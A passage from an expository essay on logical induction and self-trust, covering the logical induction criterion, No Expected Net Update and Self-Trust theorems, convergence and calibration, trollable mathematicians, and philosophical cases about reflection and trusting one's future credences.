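Another objection, raised by one of Demski's readers in an online discussion, is that the betting argument seems to add nothing. The criterion protects a reasoner only from polynomial-time traders, presumably because we think a reasoner can realistically learn, eventually, whatever polynomial-time methods can discover. But we think this is realistic because we have an algorithm that does it. We could therefore have asked directly what a reasoner can realistically know, without mentioning bets.

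The choice of traders affects which beliefs are acceptable. A polynomial-time program can compute the nth digit of pi by day n, so a logical inductor cannot keep pricing each of the ten candidates for that digit at ten cents on day n. If every trader were too slow to finish the calculation in time, and no faster method gave a better guess, ten cents could remain the right price.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time as the limit on traders' computation partly because it is mathematically convenient, and they don't claim it is the only correct choice. They expect a stricter limit to yield "dumber" inductors that run faster. Their method also works for other classes of traders, as long as a program can list them.

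Demski replied that the criterion came first and the algorithm soon after, so the hard part was finding the right condition in terms of bets. Without the criterion, the algorithm would have assorted good properties and nothing to explain why they go together. The 2016 paper supports this. Of the 17 properties it lists that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, logical inductors have 12, including prices that converge, good calibration and trust in their own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues designed them to have only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that the other ten follow.

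Some restriction on traders is also unavoidable. Suppose we allowed every computable trader, however slow. For each day, there is a sentence stating that its own price on that day will be below 50 cents. A slow enough trader could run the reasoner's program in advance to find the price, then buy the sentence if it is true or sell it if it is false. It would make at least 50 cents each time, and by waiting for each bet to pay out before making another, it would never have more than $1 at risk. No computable reasoner can withstand such a trader, so any achievable standard must exclude some of the traders that can compute the reasoner's prices in advance.

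The reader's objection is still partly right, because choosing the traders means deciding how much a reasoner should be able to work out, and the bets can't justify that choice. But the betting framework lets us derive a long list of requirements from that one choice and prove that a program can satisfy all of them at once.

### The cost of running it

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by blind search and runs more strategies each day, most of them useless. Users can't focus it on one question, such as P versus NP, because it has no method for allocating its computation among questions. No program can calculate in general how long the price of a provable sentence will take to get close to 1.

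Garrabrant and his coauthors prefer to compare their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s that predicts observations by weighing every computable hypothesis according to its simplicity and its success so far. No computer can carry it out, but the idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hoped that logical induction might be useful in a similar way, and suggested an experiment that would take a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders, and use a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. In 2016 they considered it an open empirical question whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns.

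## Self-trust in logical inductors

If a program satisfies the logical induction criterion, its prices obey a version of conservation of expected evidence, even though the criterion isn't stated in terms of later credences. The editor's bookie exploited violations of that condition with a certificate that paid out the editor's later credence. Traders in a logical inductor's market can deal in similar certificates, because the language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices. For example, the sentence "The price of X on day 100 will be above 0.7" has its own price.

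### Expecting a later price

The condition involves the program's expectation of a number V that it hasn't computed yet. Garrabrant and colleagues define this expectation in terms of prices. If V lies between 0 and 1, its expectation on day n is the average price of the n sentences "V > 0", "V > 1/n", "V > 2/n", ..., "V > (n − 1)/n". If these cost $1, 90 cents, 60 cents and 10 cents on day 4, the expectation of V is 0.65. A trader who buys a quarter of a share in each sentence pays 65 cents for a bundle that will be worth V dollars, give or take 25 cents. This margin of error shrinks as n grows.

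The later day can be any distance away. A deferral function f assigns to each day n a later day f(n), and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For example, f(n) could be n + 1, 2n or 10ⁿ.

Now take a list of sentences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such that a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call No Expected Net Update is that

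P_n(X_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(X_n)],

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides goes to zero as n grows. A companion theorem, Expected Future Expectations, extends this from sentences to numbers such as V: today's expectation of V is approximately today's expectation of the later expectation.

For example, let X_n be "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7" and let f(n) be 10ⁿ. Writing the sentence down is quick, because the number 10ⁿ has only n + 1 digits. Finding the digit takes much longer, but an efficient program can do it by day 10ⁿ, so the price on that day will be close to 0 or 1. If no efficient method can predict the digit better than chance on day n, the price on day n will be close to 0.1. By the theorem, the inductor will then assign a probability of about 0.1 to the price rising close to 1 by day 10ⁿ.

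The theorem guarantees the approximation only in the limit. For any margin, such as one cent, there is a day after which the two sides never differ by more. But the theorem doesn't show how to find that day, which can be different for every list of sentences and every f. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write that the early beliefs of a logical inductor "can be almost anything". For example, on day 1,000 a logical inductor could price a conjecture at 0.3 and expect to price it at 0.9 the next day.

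The restriction to efficiently listed sentences also matters. Suppose we choose, for each day, the sentence whose price is furthest from its expected later price. Finding this sentence requires the day's prices, which no polynomial-time program can compute in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover this list. The market could have a large gap for some sentence every day, as long as no efficient program can find that sentence.

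### The trade behind the theorem

Suppose the approximation failed because, on infinitely many days n, a share in X_n cost at least 5 cents more than the bundle that pays its later price. Like the editor's bookie, a trader could sell the share, buy the bundle, and close both positions on day f(n). The trader would keep at least 5 cents whatever happened to the price, and could then start again. It would never have more than about a dollar at risk, so its unlimited profit would violate the logical induction criterion.

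This argument requires the bundle to sell for the price of X_n on day f(n), so the program must price sentences about its own prices accurately. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to do this. If the price of X_n falls inside a range, and not too close to its edges, the price of the sentence stating this approaches $1. The remaining errors shrink toward zero, so they eventually become too small to use up the trader's 5 cents.

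The trader must also recognize day f(n) when it arrives, so f must be quick to compute. On day m, the trader can check whether f(n) = m for each n below m, abandoning any calculation that exceeds that day's time limit.

The published proof relies on the same self-knowledge but replaces the explicit trade with a theorem called preemptive learning. Roughly, if the prices of the listed sentences will always end up following some pattern, they already follow it approximately on day n. The price of X_n and the expectation of its later price will agree on day f(n), so they approximately agree on day n too.

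### From no net update to self-trust

A program can satisfy No Expected Net Update and still distrust its later credences, like the editor who distrusted their own weekend reading. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an extreme case. A program has credence 0.5 in X and is certain that it will have time to compute the answer but will get it backward, ending with credence 0 if X is true and 1 if X is false.

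A stronger theorem rules this out. Let x be 1 if X_n is true and 0 if it is false, and let q be the later price P_f(n)(X_n). Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n), through a rule that an efficient program can write down. Then

E_n[x × w] ≈ E_n[q × w].

The two contracts should have the same price on day n because the program will have computed w by day f(n), when a contract that pays x × w is worth q × w. For the program that gets its answers backward, let w be 1 if the later price is near 1 and 0 if it is near 0. Whenever w is 1, X is false, so the left side is 0. The right side is 0.5 because the program assigns probability 0.5 to the later price being 1, and a trader could exploit the difference.

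The weight w can also represent a piece of evidence E. If an efficient program can settle whether E is true by day f(n), we can set w to 1 if E is true and 0 otherwise. The theorem then becomes an approximate version of the equation Goldstein derived from the temporal sure preference principle. So for this kind of evidence, a logical inductor's later price agrees with conditioning on average, as long as its credence in E doesn't shrink toward zero.

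The Self-Trust theorem follows if we choose a weight that is positive only when the later price is above some threshold p. Then q × w is never less than p × w, so

E_n[x × w] ≳ p × E_n[w],

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that goes to zero". Dividing by E_n[w] gives, roughly,

P_now(X | P_later(X) > p) ≥ p.

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of X, it becomes at least 95% sure of X under that supposition, even if it now thinks X unlikely.

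The division makes the result less informative about price changes to which the program assigns a low probability. Suppose the error in the inequality before division is 0.001, and the program assigns probability 0.01 to its later price exceeding p. Its credence in X given a later price above p could then be as much as 0.1 below p.

Even so, this is more trust than a purely deductive reasoner can have in itself. Such a reasoner would express trust by proving, for every X, "if I ever prove X, then X is true". When X is a contradiction, the reasoner would be proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong reasoner that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Logical inductors avoid the problem by having high credence where the deductive reasoner would need a proof.

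The theorem with weights also implies that a logical inductor expects its later prices to be more accurate than its current ones. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth and use the later price as the weight, the expected improvement roughly equals the expected squared change in price. Suppose X costs 50 cents and the program assigns equal probability to later prices of 30 and 70 cents. The expected penalty is 0.25 for keeping the present price and 0.21 for adopting the later one. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-cent change.

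The conditions in this section are all about the program's own expectations, so a program that correctly assigned probability 1 to its credences never changing would satisfy every one of them, however bad those credences were.

### A sentence about its own later price

The Self-Trust inequality is weaker than reflection, which would require the credence in X, given a later credence of exactly a, to be a. Logical inductors don't satisfy reflection in this exact form, and they shouldn't. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence X that is true if and only if the inductor's credence in X on day f(n) is below 0.5. If that later credence is exactly 0.5, X is false, so the right credence in X given this information is 0, but reflection would require 0.5. If the later credence is 0.4, X is true, and the right credence is 1 rather than the 0.4 that reflection would require.

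Skyrms's derivation of reflection fails here because it assumes that someone who ends with credence 0.5 will then pay 50 cents for a ticket on "X is true and my credence is 0.5". For this X, that conjunction is a contradiction, so the ticket can never pay.

The price on day f(n) will be extremely close to 0.5. If it were clearly lower, traders would see that X was true and buy. If it were clearly higher, they would see that X was false and sell. Since each trader's demand must change continuously with the price, it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5. The price settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. By No Expected Net Update, the price of X on day n is close to 0.5 as well.

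The Self-Trust theorem handles such sentences with a blurred threshold of width δ, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a continuous indicator. The weight w is 0 if the later price is at or below p, rises linearly to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above p + δ.

For example, if p = 0.5, a sharp threshold would make w jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the later price exceeded 0.5. The program would give about a one-half chance to the later price exceeding 0.5, so the right side of the inequality would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The left side would be 0, because X is false whenever w is 1, so the inequality would fail by about 0.25. If the threshold is instead blurred with δ = 0.01 and the later price turns out to be 0.5000001, the weight is only 0.00001. Both sides are then close to 0, and the inequality holds apart from a tiny error.

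With p = 0.49 and the same δ, the weight is almost exactly 1 whether the later price is just below 0.5 or just above it. Learning the weight therefore gives almost no information about whether X is true. The left side is about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49, so the inequality holds again.

The blur can shrink each day, even by half, as long as an efficient program can compute its width. It only has to keep the present program from accessing the later price too precisely. A logical inductor's credence in X is near 0 given a later price of exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given a later price extremely close to 0.5.

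I think the inductor is right both times. An exact later price is extra information, because on day f(n) the program will have only approximate estimates of its own prices. Someone who has that information has no reason to defer to a credence formed without it.

### Trust in a modest expert

Philosophers have met the same problem in asking how to defer to experts. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call an expert "modest" if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Your later self is modest, for example, if it is unsure of its own exact credences. Reflection cannot hold for a modest expert, because once you suppose that the expert's opinions are exactly such-and-such, you are certain that they are, while the expert is not.

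One popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning exactly what its own opinions are. This gives the right answer for the sentence X about its own later price, since a program that learned that this price was exactly 0.5 would conclude that X was false. But New Reflection is too weak in general. Suppose you think two possibilities, a and b, are equally likely, and an expert gives a credence of only 0.2 to whichever is actual. Learning the expert's exact opinions would make both you and the expert certain which possibility is actual, so New Reflection holds. Your expectation of the expert's credence in a also equals your own credence, 0.5, but at even odds this expert would always bet on the wrong possibility.

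Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's credences make it. They call this condition Value. They compare it with several conditions on credences, including:

- **Simple Trust:** your credence in any claim, given that the expert's credence in it is at least t, is at least t.
- **Total Trust:** your expectation of any numerical quantity, given that the expert's expectation of it is at least t, is at least t.

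"Deference Done Better" proves that Total Trust is equivalent to Value when there are finitely many possibilities. Simple Trust isn't enough to guarantee Value. In one of the paper's examples, you have credences 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three possibilities, and a bet would win $29, lose $3 or lose $13 in them, respectively. You satisfy Simple Trust for every claim, and the expert would accept the bet under any of the three opinions the expert might hold. But by your credences the bet loses 26 cents on average, so you would rather decide for yourself, which violates Value.

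The comparison with logical inductors is my own. The Self-Trust theorem has the form of Simple Trust, with a blurred threshold and an error that goes to zero. The theorem with weights also holds for numerical quantities. If we choose a weight that is positive only when the later expectation of a quantity is above t, we get a similar approximate version of Total Trust. So a logical inductor's trust in its later self covers bets with several possible payoffs as well as the probabilities of single claims.

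Logical inductors also satisfy conservation of expected evidence, which Value doesn't require. Suppose you think a and b equally likely, and the expert's credence in a is 0.9 if a is actual and 0.2 if b is. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in either case, so you should prefer its decisions to your own. But your expectation of its credence in a is 0.55, while yours is 0.5. If the expert were your later self, a bookie could reverse the trades made with the editor and gain 5 cents from you whatever happened.

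Dorst and colleagues are inclined to doubt that bets like this reveal irrationality, because the ticket's later price depends on what you come to believe, so the bookie isn't offering one fixed option. The logical induction criterion does count such profits, since its traders buy and sell at each day's price. The disagreement makes little difference for a logical inductor in the long run, because its estimates of its own prices become almost exact. The expert in the example, however, is badly mistaken about itself. When its credence in a is 0.9, it gives a 10% chance to that credence being 0.2.

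### Trust in the final price

These theorems all concern a logical inductor's trust in its prices on a later day whose number a program can compute. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, shows that the same trust need not extend to the price a sentence converges to. His example is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with an added instruction to set all prices to zero forever if a contradiction ever turns up among the theorems. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so this never happens. But the axioms cannot prove that it won't, so the inductor's credence in their consistency stays below 1 by some fixed amount.

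The price of a tautology such as "Y or not Y" approaches $1. The program's expectation of the final price approaches only its credence that arithmetic is consistent, because the final price would be zero if a contradiction existed. The program therefore becomes almost certain of the tautology while expecting to end up less certain. This problem doesn't arise for the price on any particular day f(n), because the program learns that no contradiction will have turned up by then. Garrabrant asked whether there could be another logical inductor for which arithmetic can prove that every sentence has a final price, and which also expects that price to equal its present one.

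## Settling down and being calibrated

A sentence has a final price only if its price converges, meaning that it settles toward one number instead of swinging up and down forever. Skyrms argued that coherent people must be certain that their own credences will converge. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's credences do converge, whatever the inductor expects. The difference matters when the world behaves in a way that a person's beliefs did not allow for.

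### Certain of converging

Skyrms's result applies to black-box learning, in which a person has one credence before an episode and another after it, and nothing is assumed about what happened in between. Over an endless series of episodes, conservation of expected evidence makes the person's credences in a claim a martingale, meaning that the expected next credence, given everything so far, equals the present one.

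To see why such credences should converge, suppose a trader can buy and sell tickets with a mathematician at prices set by the mathematician's credences. The trader buys a ticket that pays $1 if a conjecture is true when the credence falls below 0.4, sells it when the credence rises above 0.6, and then repeats. Each purchase and sale together earn at least 20 cents. The trader can lose money only by holding a ticket whose price never recovers, and that loss is less than 40 cents.

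The mathematician doesn't expect any price to rise or fall on average, so they expect the trader to gain nothing on average. The expected number of completed swings can therefore be at most 0.40/0.20 = 2. This means the mathematician's credence in 100 or more swings by any given day is at most 2%, and in 1,000 or more at most 0.2%. An endless series of swings would exceed every such number, so the mathematician must give it credence zero. The same argument works for any other pair of thresholds. This is the martingale convergence theorem, which Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) applied to coherent changes of belief.

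The last step assumes countable additivity, the rule that the credence that some possibility in an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The 2% limit applies to the claim that 100 swings will be complete by any given day, such as day 1,000. Countable additivity extends the limit to the claim that they will ever be complete. Without it, a person could give credence zero to the hundredth swing being completed on each particular day, and still be certain that it will be completed someday.

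Skyrms gets countable additivity by letting people make infinitely many bets at once, which he admits is an idealization. Some philosophers deny that any betting argument for countable additivity could be valid. Lopez-Wild replies in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that a standard version of this objection confuses different senses in which random quantities can converge. Bruno de Finetti's approach would allow only finitely many bets at each time. This leads to a condition stronger than ordinary additivity but weaker than countable additivity, and Skyrms reports that Zabell recovers a version of the convergence result from it in *It All Adds Up* (2002). The conclusion therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of betting rules. Its more serious limitation is that it describes only what the person is certain of.

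### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Demski shows the limitation with a fair coin. An observer is sure that the coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2.

Each head doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the observer's credence in each hypothesis is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves it by 1/6, to 1/3 or 2/3. With a fair coin, the numbers are equal infinitely often (with probability 1), so the credences never settle.

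This observer conditions perfectly and was certain that the credences would converge. Under either hypothesis, the counts are expected to be equal only three times, including the start. The martingale theorem allows exceptions to which the observer gives credence zero, and a fair coin is one of them.

The swings get much larger than 1/6. A fair coin eventually produces every possible lead for heads and for tails, and a lead of ten puts the credence in one hypothesis above 0.999. After 1,000 tosses, the observer has a better than three in four chance of being more than 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. Their predictions also get worse. An observer who gives heads a probability of 2/3 has an average squared penalty of about 0.278 per toss, compared with 0.25 for someone who stays at 1/2.

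Demski thinks that a rational person who has seen their credence rise and collapse many times should eventually notice the pattern and take the next rise less seriously. Conditioning doesn't allow this, because a head always doubles the odds, however many times the credence has collapsed before.

### A richer prior

The obvious Bayesian reply is that the observer should have included the fair coin among the hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession includes every possible bias. It estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After seven heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 8/12. If the coin's bias is fixed, these estimates converge to the true chance of heads.

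Demski's answer is a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. Laplace's estimate of the chance of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. A defender can add hypotheses in which each toss depends on the one before, and will soon predict these runs very well. Demski could then look for another sequence that defeats the new prior. He doesn't claim to know who would win in the end.

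The defender may not be able to finish it by including everything, because two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other perfectly. Each could use the prediction to do something else. The defender can reply that the players would still learn to treat each other's moves as random, which may be the best hypothesis available. Bayesians do tend to converge on their best hypothesis when there is a single best one, but in Demski's example there isn't, because 1/3 and 2/3 are equally far from the truth.

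The failure to converge depends on an exact tie. If the coin's chance of heads were 0.500001, the observer would eventually become certain that the chance is 2/3, though it would take roughly 250 billion tosses for the bias to produce a lead as large as the one random variation typically produces. Convergence on its own is therefore a modest virtue, since a person can settle on something false.

The richest prior that people usually consider is Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis. When a computable process generates the data, Solomonoff induction's predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik, in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, call this Solomonoff's central result, but they also found sequences of fair coin tosses that pass every effective test of randomness and on which the predictions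 fail to converge. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends the argument to any computable source that satisfies a boundedness condition. These exceptions have probability zero under the true source, so they don't contradict Solomonoff's theorem.

Less seems to be known about sources that no program can compute, which lie outside the hypotheses. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether the predictions converge for a coin with an uncomputable bias, and whether they converge for fair coin tosses that alternate with bits from an uncomputable adversary.

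In the online discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) analyzes a hostile sequence that always continues with whichever bit the predictor thinks less likely. Each bit then has a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so the first n bits together have a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. But one of the predictor's hypotheses is a program that prints those n bits. This program is n + c bits long, where c is a fixed number, so the n bits together must have a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ.

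The predictor therefore can't keep giving the actual bit a probability that is below 1/2 by a fixed margin. If c were 100, it could give the actual bit a probability of 0.4 or less at most about 310 times. In the long run its predictions approach 1/2, which is a sensible response to an opponent it can't predict, even though its best guess is wrong every time.

This result is about predictions of the next bit, but in Demski's coin example, the credences that failed to settle were about the hypotheses behind the tosses. He isn't sure whether Solomonoff induction's credences about which program is producing the data always converge, and the usual proofs don't show that they do.

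### Proofs in a misleading order

Ties are rare among coins, but Demski thinks the problem is severe in mathematics, where even an ordinary stream of proofs can keep raising and lowering a credence. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he considers a mathematician whose credences come from a computable prior and who conditions on each theorem that someone proves to them. The prior respects "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem probability zero. A "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove can drive the mathematician's credence in any undecided sentence X as low or as high as they like, without saying anything false.

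Suppose the credence in X is 0.5. The troll looks for a theorem T that the mathematician considers at most 50% likely if X is true. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a credence above 1/2 conditional on X, every refutable sentence would have a conditional credence below 1/2, and a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing these credences. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

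The troll now proves "if X, then T", which is a theorem because T is. If the mathematician's credence in T given X was 0.4, ruling out the cases where X is true and T is false lowers the weight on X from 0.5 to 0.2. The weight on not-X stays at 0.5, so after rescaling, the credence in X is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Repeating this with new theorems at least halves the odds of X each time. Using not-X instead raises the credence in X again. This argument is mostly Garrabrant's, and Demski proves a similar result for a mathematician who conditions on the fact that a sentence is provable.

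The Banach–Tarski paradox shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may well lower a mathematician's confidence in the axiom.

Few mathematicians face a malicious prover like the troll, and the result doesn't show that ordinary orders of proof make credences swing forever. Demski's main concern is that a reasoner who decides what to prove next might mislead itself. The troll can also manipulate credences in sentences that someone will later prove or refute, so the damage isn't limited to questions the axioms leave open.

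According to one diagnosis, which Demski heard in a discussion at MIRI, the mathematician ignores how the evidence was selected. Someone who sees only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions if a friend is picking out the red ones on purpose. The participant in Gallow's example made a similar mistake by conditioning on "green" rather than on the fact that they had learned "green" and not "sphere".

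*An Untrollable Mathematician*, which Demski posted in January 2018, presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that takes the order of announcements into account. Eisenstat gives every sentence a positive probability of being drawn, then imagines drawing an endless sequence of sentences at random, rejecting any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones. The credence in X is the probability that X appears somewhere in the sequence. When someone proves X as, say, the fifth theorem, the mathematician conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is X".

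A troll cannot push Eisenstat's mathematician arbitrarily close to certainty about an undecided sentence X, because X or not-X could always be the next sentence drawn. If each has a selection probability of 0.001, the credence in X stays between 0.001 and 0.999 until X is decided. The mathematician's credences also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences eventually appear, not on their order.

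However, this prior learns very little. Earlier theorems affect later draws only by ruling out sentences that contradict them, so even after a million confirmed cases of a pattern, the mathematician has no particular reason to expect the next case to fit. Demski calls it "a pretty dumb prior" and argues that every prior that avoids the problem will be similarly dumb. His *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still ranks logical induction, which trolls can't exploit either, as the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

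### Prices that have to settle

The trader who bought below 0.4 and sold above 0.6 also explains why a logical inductor's credences converge. Skyrms's argument used the profit that the mathematician expects the trader to make, but the argument for logical induction uses the trader's actual profit. Each completed swing earns the trader at least 20 cents, and the trader never has more than 40 cents at risk. If the price of a sentence crossed from below 0.4 to above 0.6 infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without bound, and the market would violate the logical induction criterion. The swings must therefore end, and the same holds for every other pair of thresholds, so the price has a limit.

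The full proof differs only in that the trader has to phase in its purchases gradually as the price falls, because traders' demand must be continuous. The argument doesn't require the program to have a true hypothesis or to expect convergence, and it works for any order in which a deductive process outputs the theorems. If a troll pushed the price of X up and down, the trader would profit and eventually have enough money to hold the price still.

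In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built, the cap on each trader's winnings also limits the number of price swings. If this trader were tenth on the list with a $1 budget, its winnings would be capped at $6,144, which would allow at most about 30,700 swings. But the price could stay still for a million days between swings.

Other traders, who profit from underpriced theorems and inconsistent prices, force the prices to settle on values that obey the laws of probability. This reasoning doesn't establish a single correct price for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

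### Calibration

Convergence concerns the price of one sentence over many days, while calibration concerns prices across many sentences. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it prices at 0.80 turn out to be true, and likewise for its other prices.

Anyone who prices a hundred claims at 0.80 expects 80 of them to be true. The observer of Demski's coin usually prices heads at about 0.67 or 0.33 and expects heads at those rates, but it comes up half the time in both cases. Conditioning never corrects the mistake, because no hypothesis in the prior explains it. As Demski points out, many people who recommend Bayes' rule also track their own calibration, though the rule gives them no way to act on what they find.

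A trader can profit from miscalibrated prices. If claims priced at 0.80 come true 90% of the time, someone who buys a share of each gains 10 cents a share on average. If the pattern lasts and the trader can limit the losses, the profit can grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, Recurring Calibration, is weaker than this argument suggests. Take a list of sentences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on that an efficient program can write down, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let xᵢ be 1 if Xᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Choose a range of prices from a to b, such as 0.79 to 0.81. Let the weight wᵢ be 0 if the price of Xᵢ on day i is outside the range and 1 if it is well inside, with blurred edges like those in the Self-Trust theorem. The frequency of truth among the first n sentences, counting only those priced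 in the range, is

Fₙ = (w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ).

Suppose the weights add up to infinity, so that the inductor keeps using prices in this range. Then if Fₙ converges, its limit is between a and b. If Fₙ doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some number between a and b infinitely often.

In the second case, a logical inductor's record can be very poor. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a far-off digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict these digits in time, the right price for each sentence is 0.5, and the inductor's prices approach that value. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined. After a true cluster, more than 90% of the sentences so far are true, and after a false cluster, fewer than about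 10% are. The frequency of true sentences therefore keeps crossing 50% without settling there.

A trader can't profit from these swings, because buying a million tickets in one cluster amounts to making the same bet a million times. It seems right that the theorem doesn't guarantee more here. The inductor's prices are as good as anyone could ask for, so the problem is judging them by a simple count.

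Calibration can also be too easy to achieve. Suppose a forecaster prices 100 claims at 0.80 and only 70 are true. If the forecaster also prices 50 certainties at 0.80, then 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%. A further theorem, Recurring Unbiasedness, guards against this by covering other weighted selections of sentences too. The weights can follow any rule that an efficient program can write down and that depends continuously on the prices, as long as they add up to infinity. For each such selection, the weighted average gap between price and truth must return arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it must converge to zero. The average gap among the forecaster's certainties is 0.20, so a logical inductor could not keep pricing them at 0.80 if an efficient program could pick them out.

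With quick enough feedback, the average gap converges to zero even if the frequencies never settle. Feedback is quick enough when the selected sentences are so far apart that an efficient program can find out whether each one is true before the inductor has to price the next. For the clusters, this would mean checking sentences so widely spaced that the digit each one depends on is known before the next comes up.

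For Solomonoff induction, the corresponding question seems to be open when the data come from outside its hypotheses. Ebtekar shows that if its predictions for the next bit converge to a single number, that number must be the true frequency of 1s. But the predictions might keep fluctuating. In a sequence that is half 1s, the predictor might give a 1 almost no chance whenever the next bit is 0, and a chance of 0.5 whenever it is 1. Its predictions would then average about 0.25, although the true frequency is 0.5, and every bit given even odds would turn out to be a 1. A program that could approximate these predictions fast enough would detect the pattern, and the predictor includes every such program among its hypotheses. The failure is therefore possible only if the predictions take longer to approximate than any computable limit allows, and Ebtekar leaves open whether that can happen.

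## When a future belief deserves trust

Convergence and calibration describe how credences behave over a long run of days. Someone who plans to sleep on a decision needs to know whether to rely on the one credence they will have in the morning. Reflection requires them to rely on it, because their present credence in a claim, given that their later credence in it will be a, must be a. Rescorla reports that most philosophers find this implausible, and it is easy to describe later credences that nobody should trust.

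### A drug, a dinner and a magician

In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone knows they will take it within the hour. Reflection requires them to be 99% sure already that they can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence about flying, so their credence should stay at, say, 0.001. A bookie can then buy from them, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly, and sell it back for 99 cents once the drug takes effect.

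Christensen disputes the premise that a sure loss from bets made on different days reveals a fault. He thinks one person's credences at different times may disagree, just as two people's may. A bookie could make the same profit by buying a bet from a sober person and selling it to a drugged one, and we wouldn't call either of them inconsistent. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that people couldn't plan or draw inferences if their beliefs at different times fitted together no better than those of strangers, and that Christensen's defense would also require rejecting the betting argument for conditioning.

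William Talbott's example, also from 1991, is about forgetting. Someone who eats spaghetti one night in ten is 99% sure that they ate it last night. In a year they will have forgotten, and their credence that they ate spaghetti on that date will be 10%. A bookie can sell them a ticket now for 99 cents that pays $1 if they ate spaghetti that night, then buy it back next year for 10 cents.

This case is an objection to the premise that the bookie needs no knowledge the bettor lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that the diner must also have forgotten the first bet, because if they remembered paying 99 cents for the ticket, they could work out what they had eaten. The encyclopedia rejects any limit on what the bookie may know, though one seems reasonable for people who forget. Such a limit doesn't help with LSQ, which leaves memory intact.

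Frank Arntzenius described a variant in which a traveler loses confidence in a belief without forgetting anything. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take the traveler to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the traveler's memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains. A traveler on the mountain path is certain of the route, but on arrival their credence in it will fall to 1/2, because they would have the same memories either way.

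*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) keeps reflection for learning and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. For example, if the diner finds a note next year recording the credence they had the morning after the meal, they should adopt that credence.

A third kind of case involves expected bias. Maher's example in *Diachronic Rationality* is a person who will be sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. Another of his examples, which Briggs works through, is less obvious. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and either way he is so persuasive that you will become certain of what he tells you. Given that you will become certain of heads, your present credence in heads should be

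0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

but reflection requires 1.

The disputed premise is that a ticket will be worth whatever you later pay for it. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if you become certain of heads and the coin did land heads. You should price it at 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5 cents today. A ticket that pays $1 if you become certain of heads, however the coin landed, should cost 50 cents. After Persi speaks, you will think the two tickets equally valuable, so a bookie who buys the first from you and sells you the second makes 2.5 cents. You can foresee this and still think 47.5 cents is the right price, because you know that Persi will make you overconfident.

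Your credence in heads satisfies conservation of expected evidence, because it is now 0.5 and is equally likely to end at 1 or 0. A check for predictable rises or falls in that credence would therefore miss the problem.

### Discounting for expected error

Briggs's solution is to restrict reflection to people who are certain that they will condition, and that the evidence they condition on will be true. Everyone else should subtract an expected error D:

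P_now(X | P_later(X) = a) = a − D.

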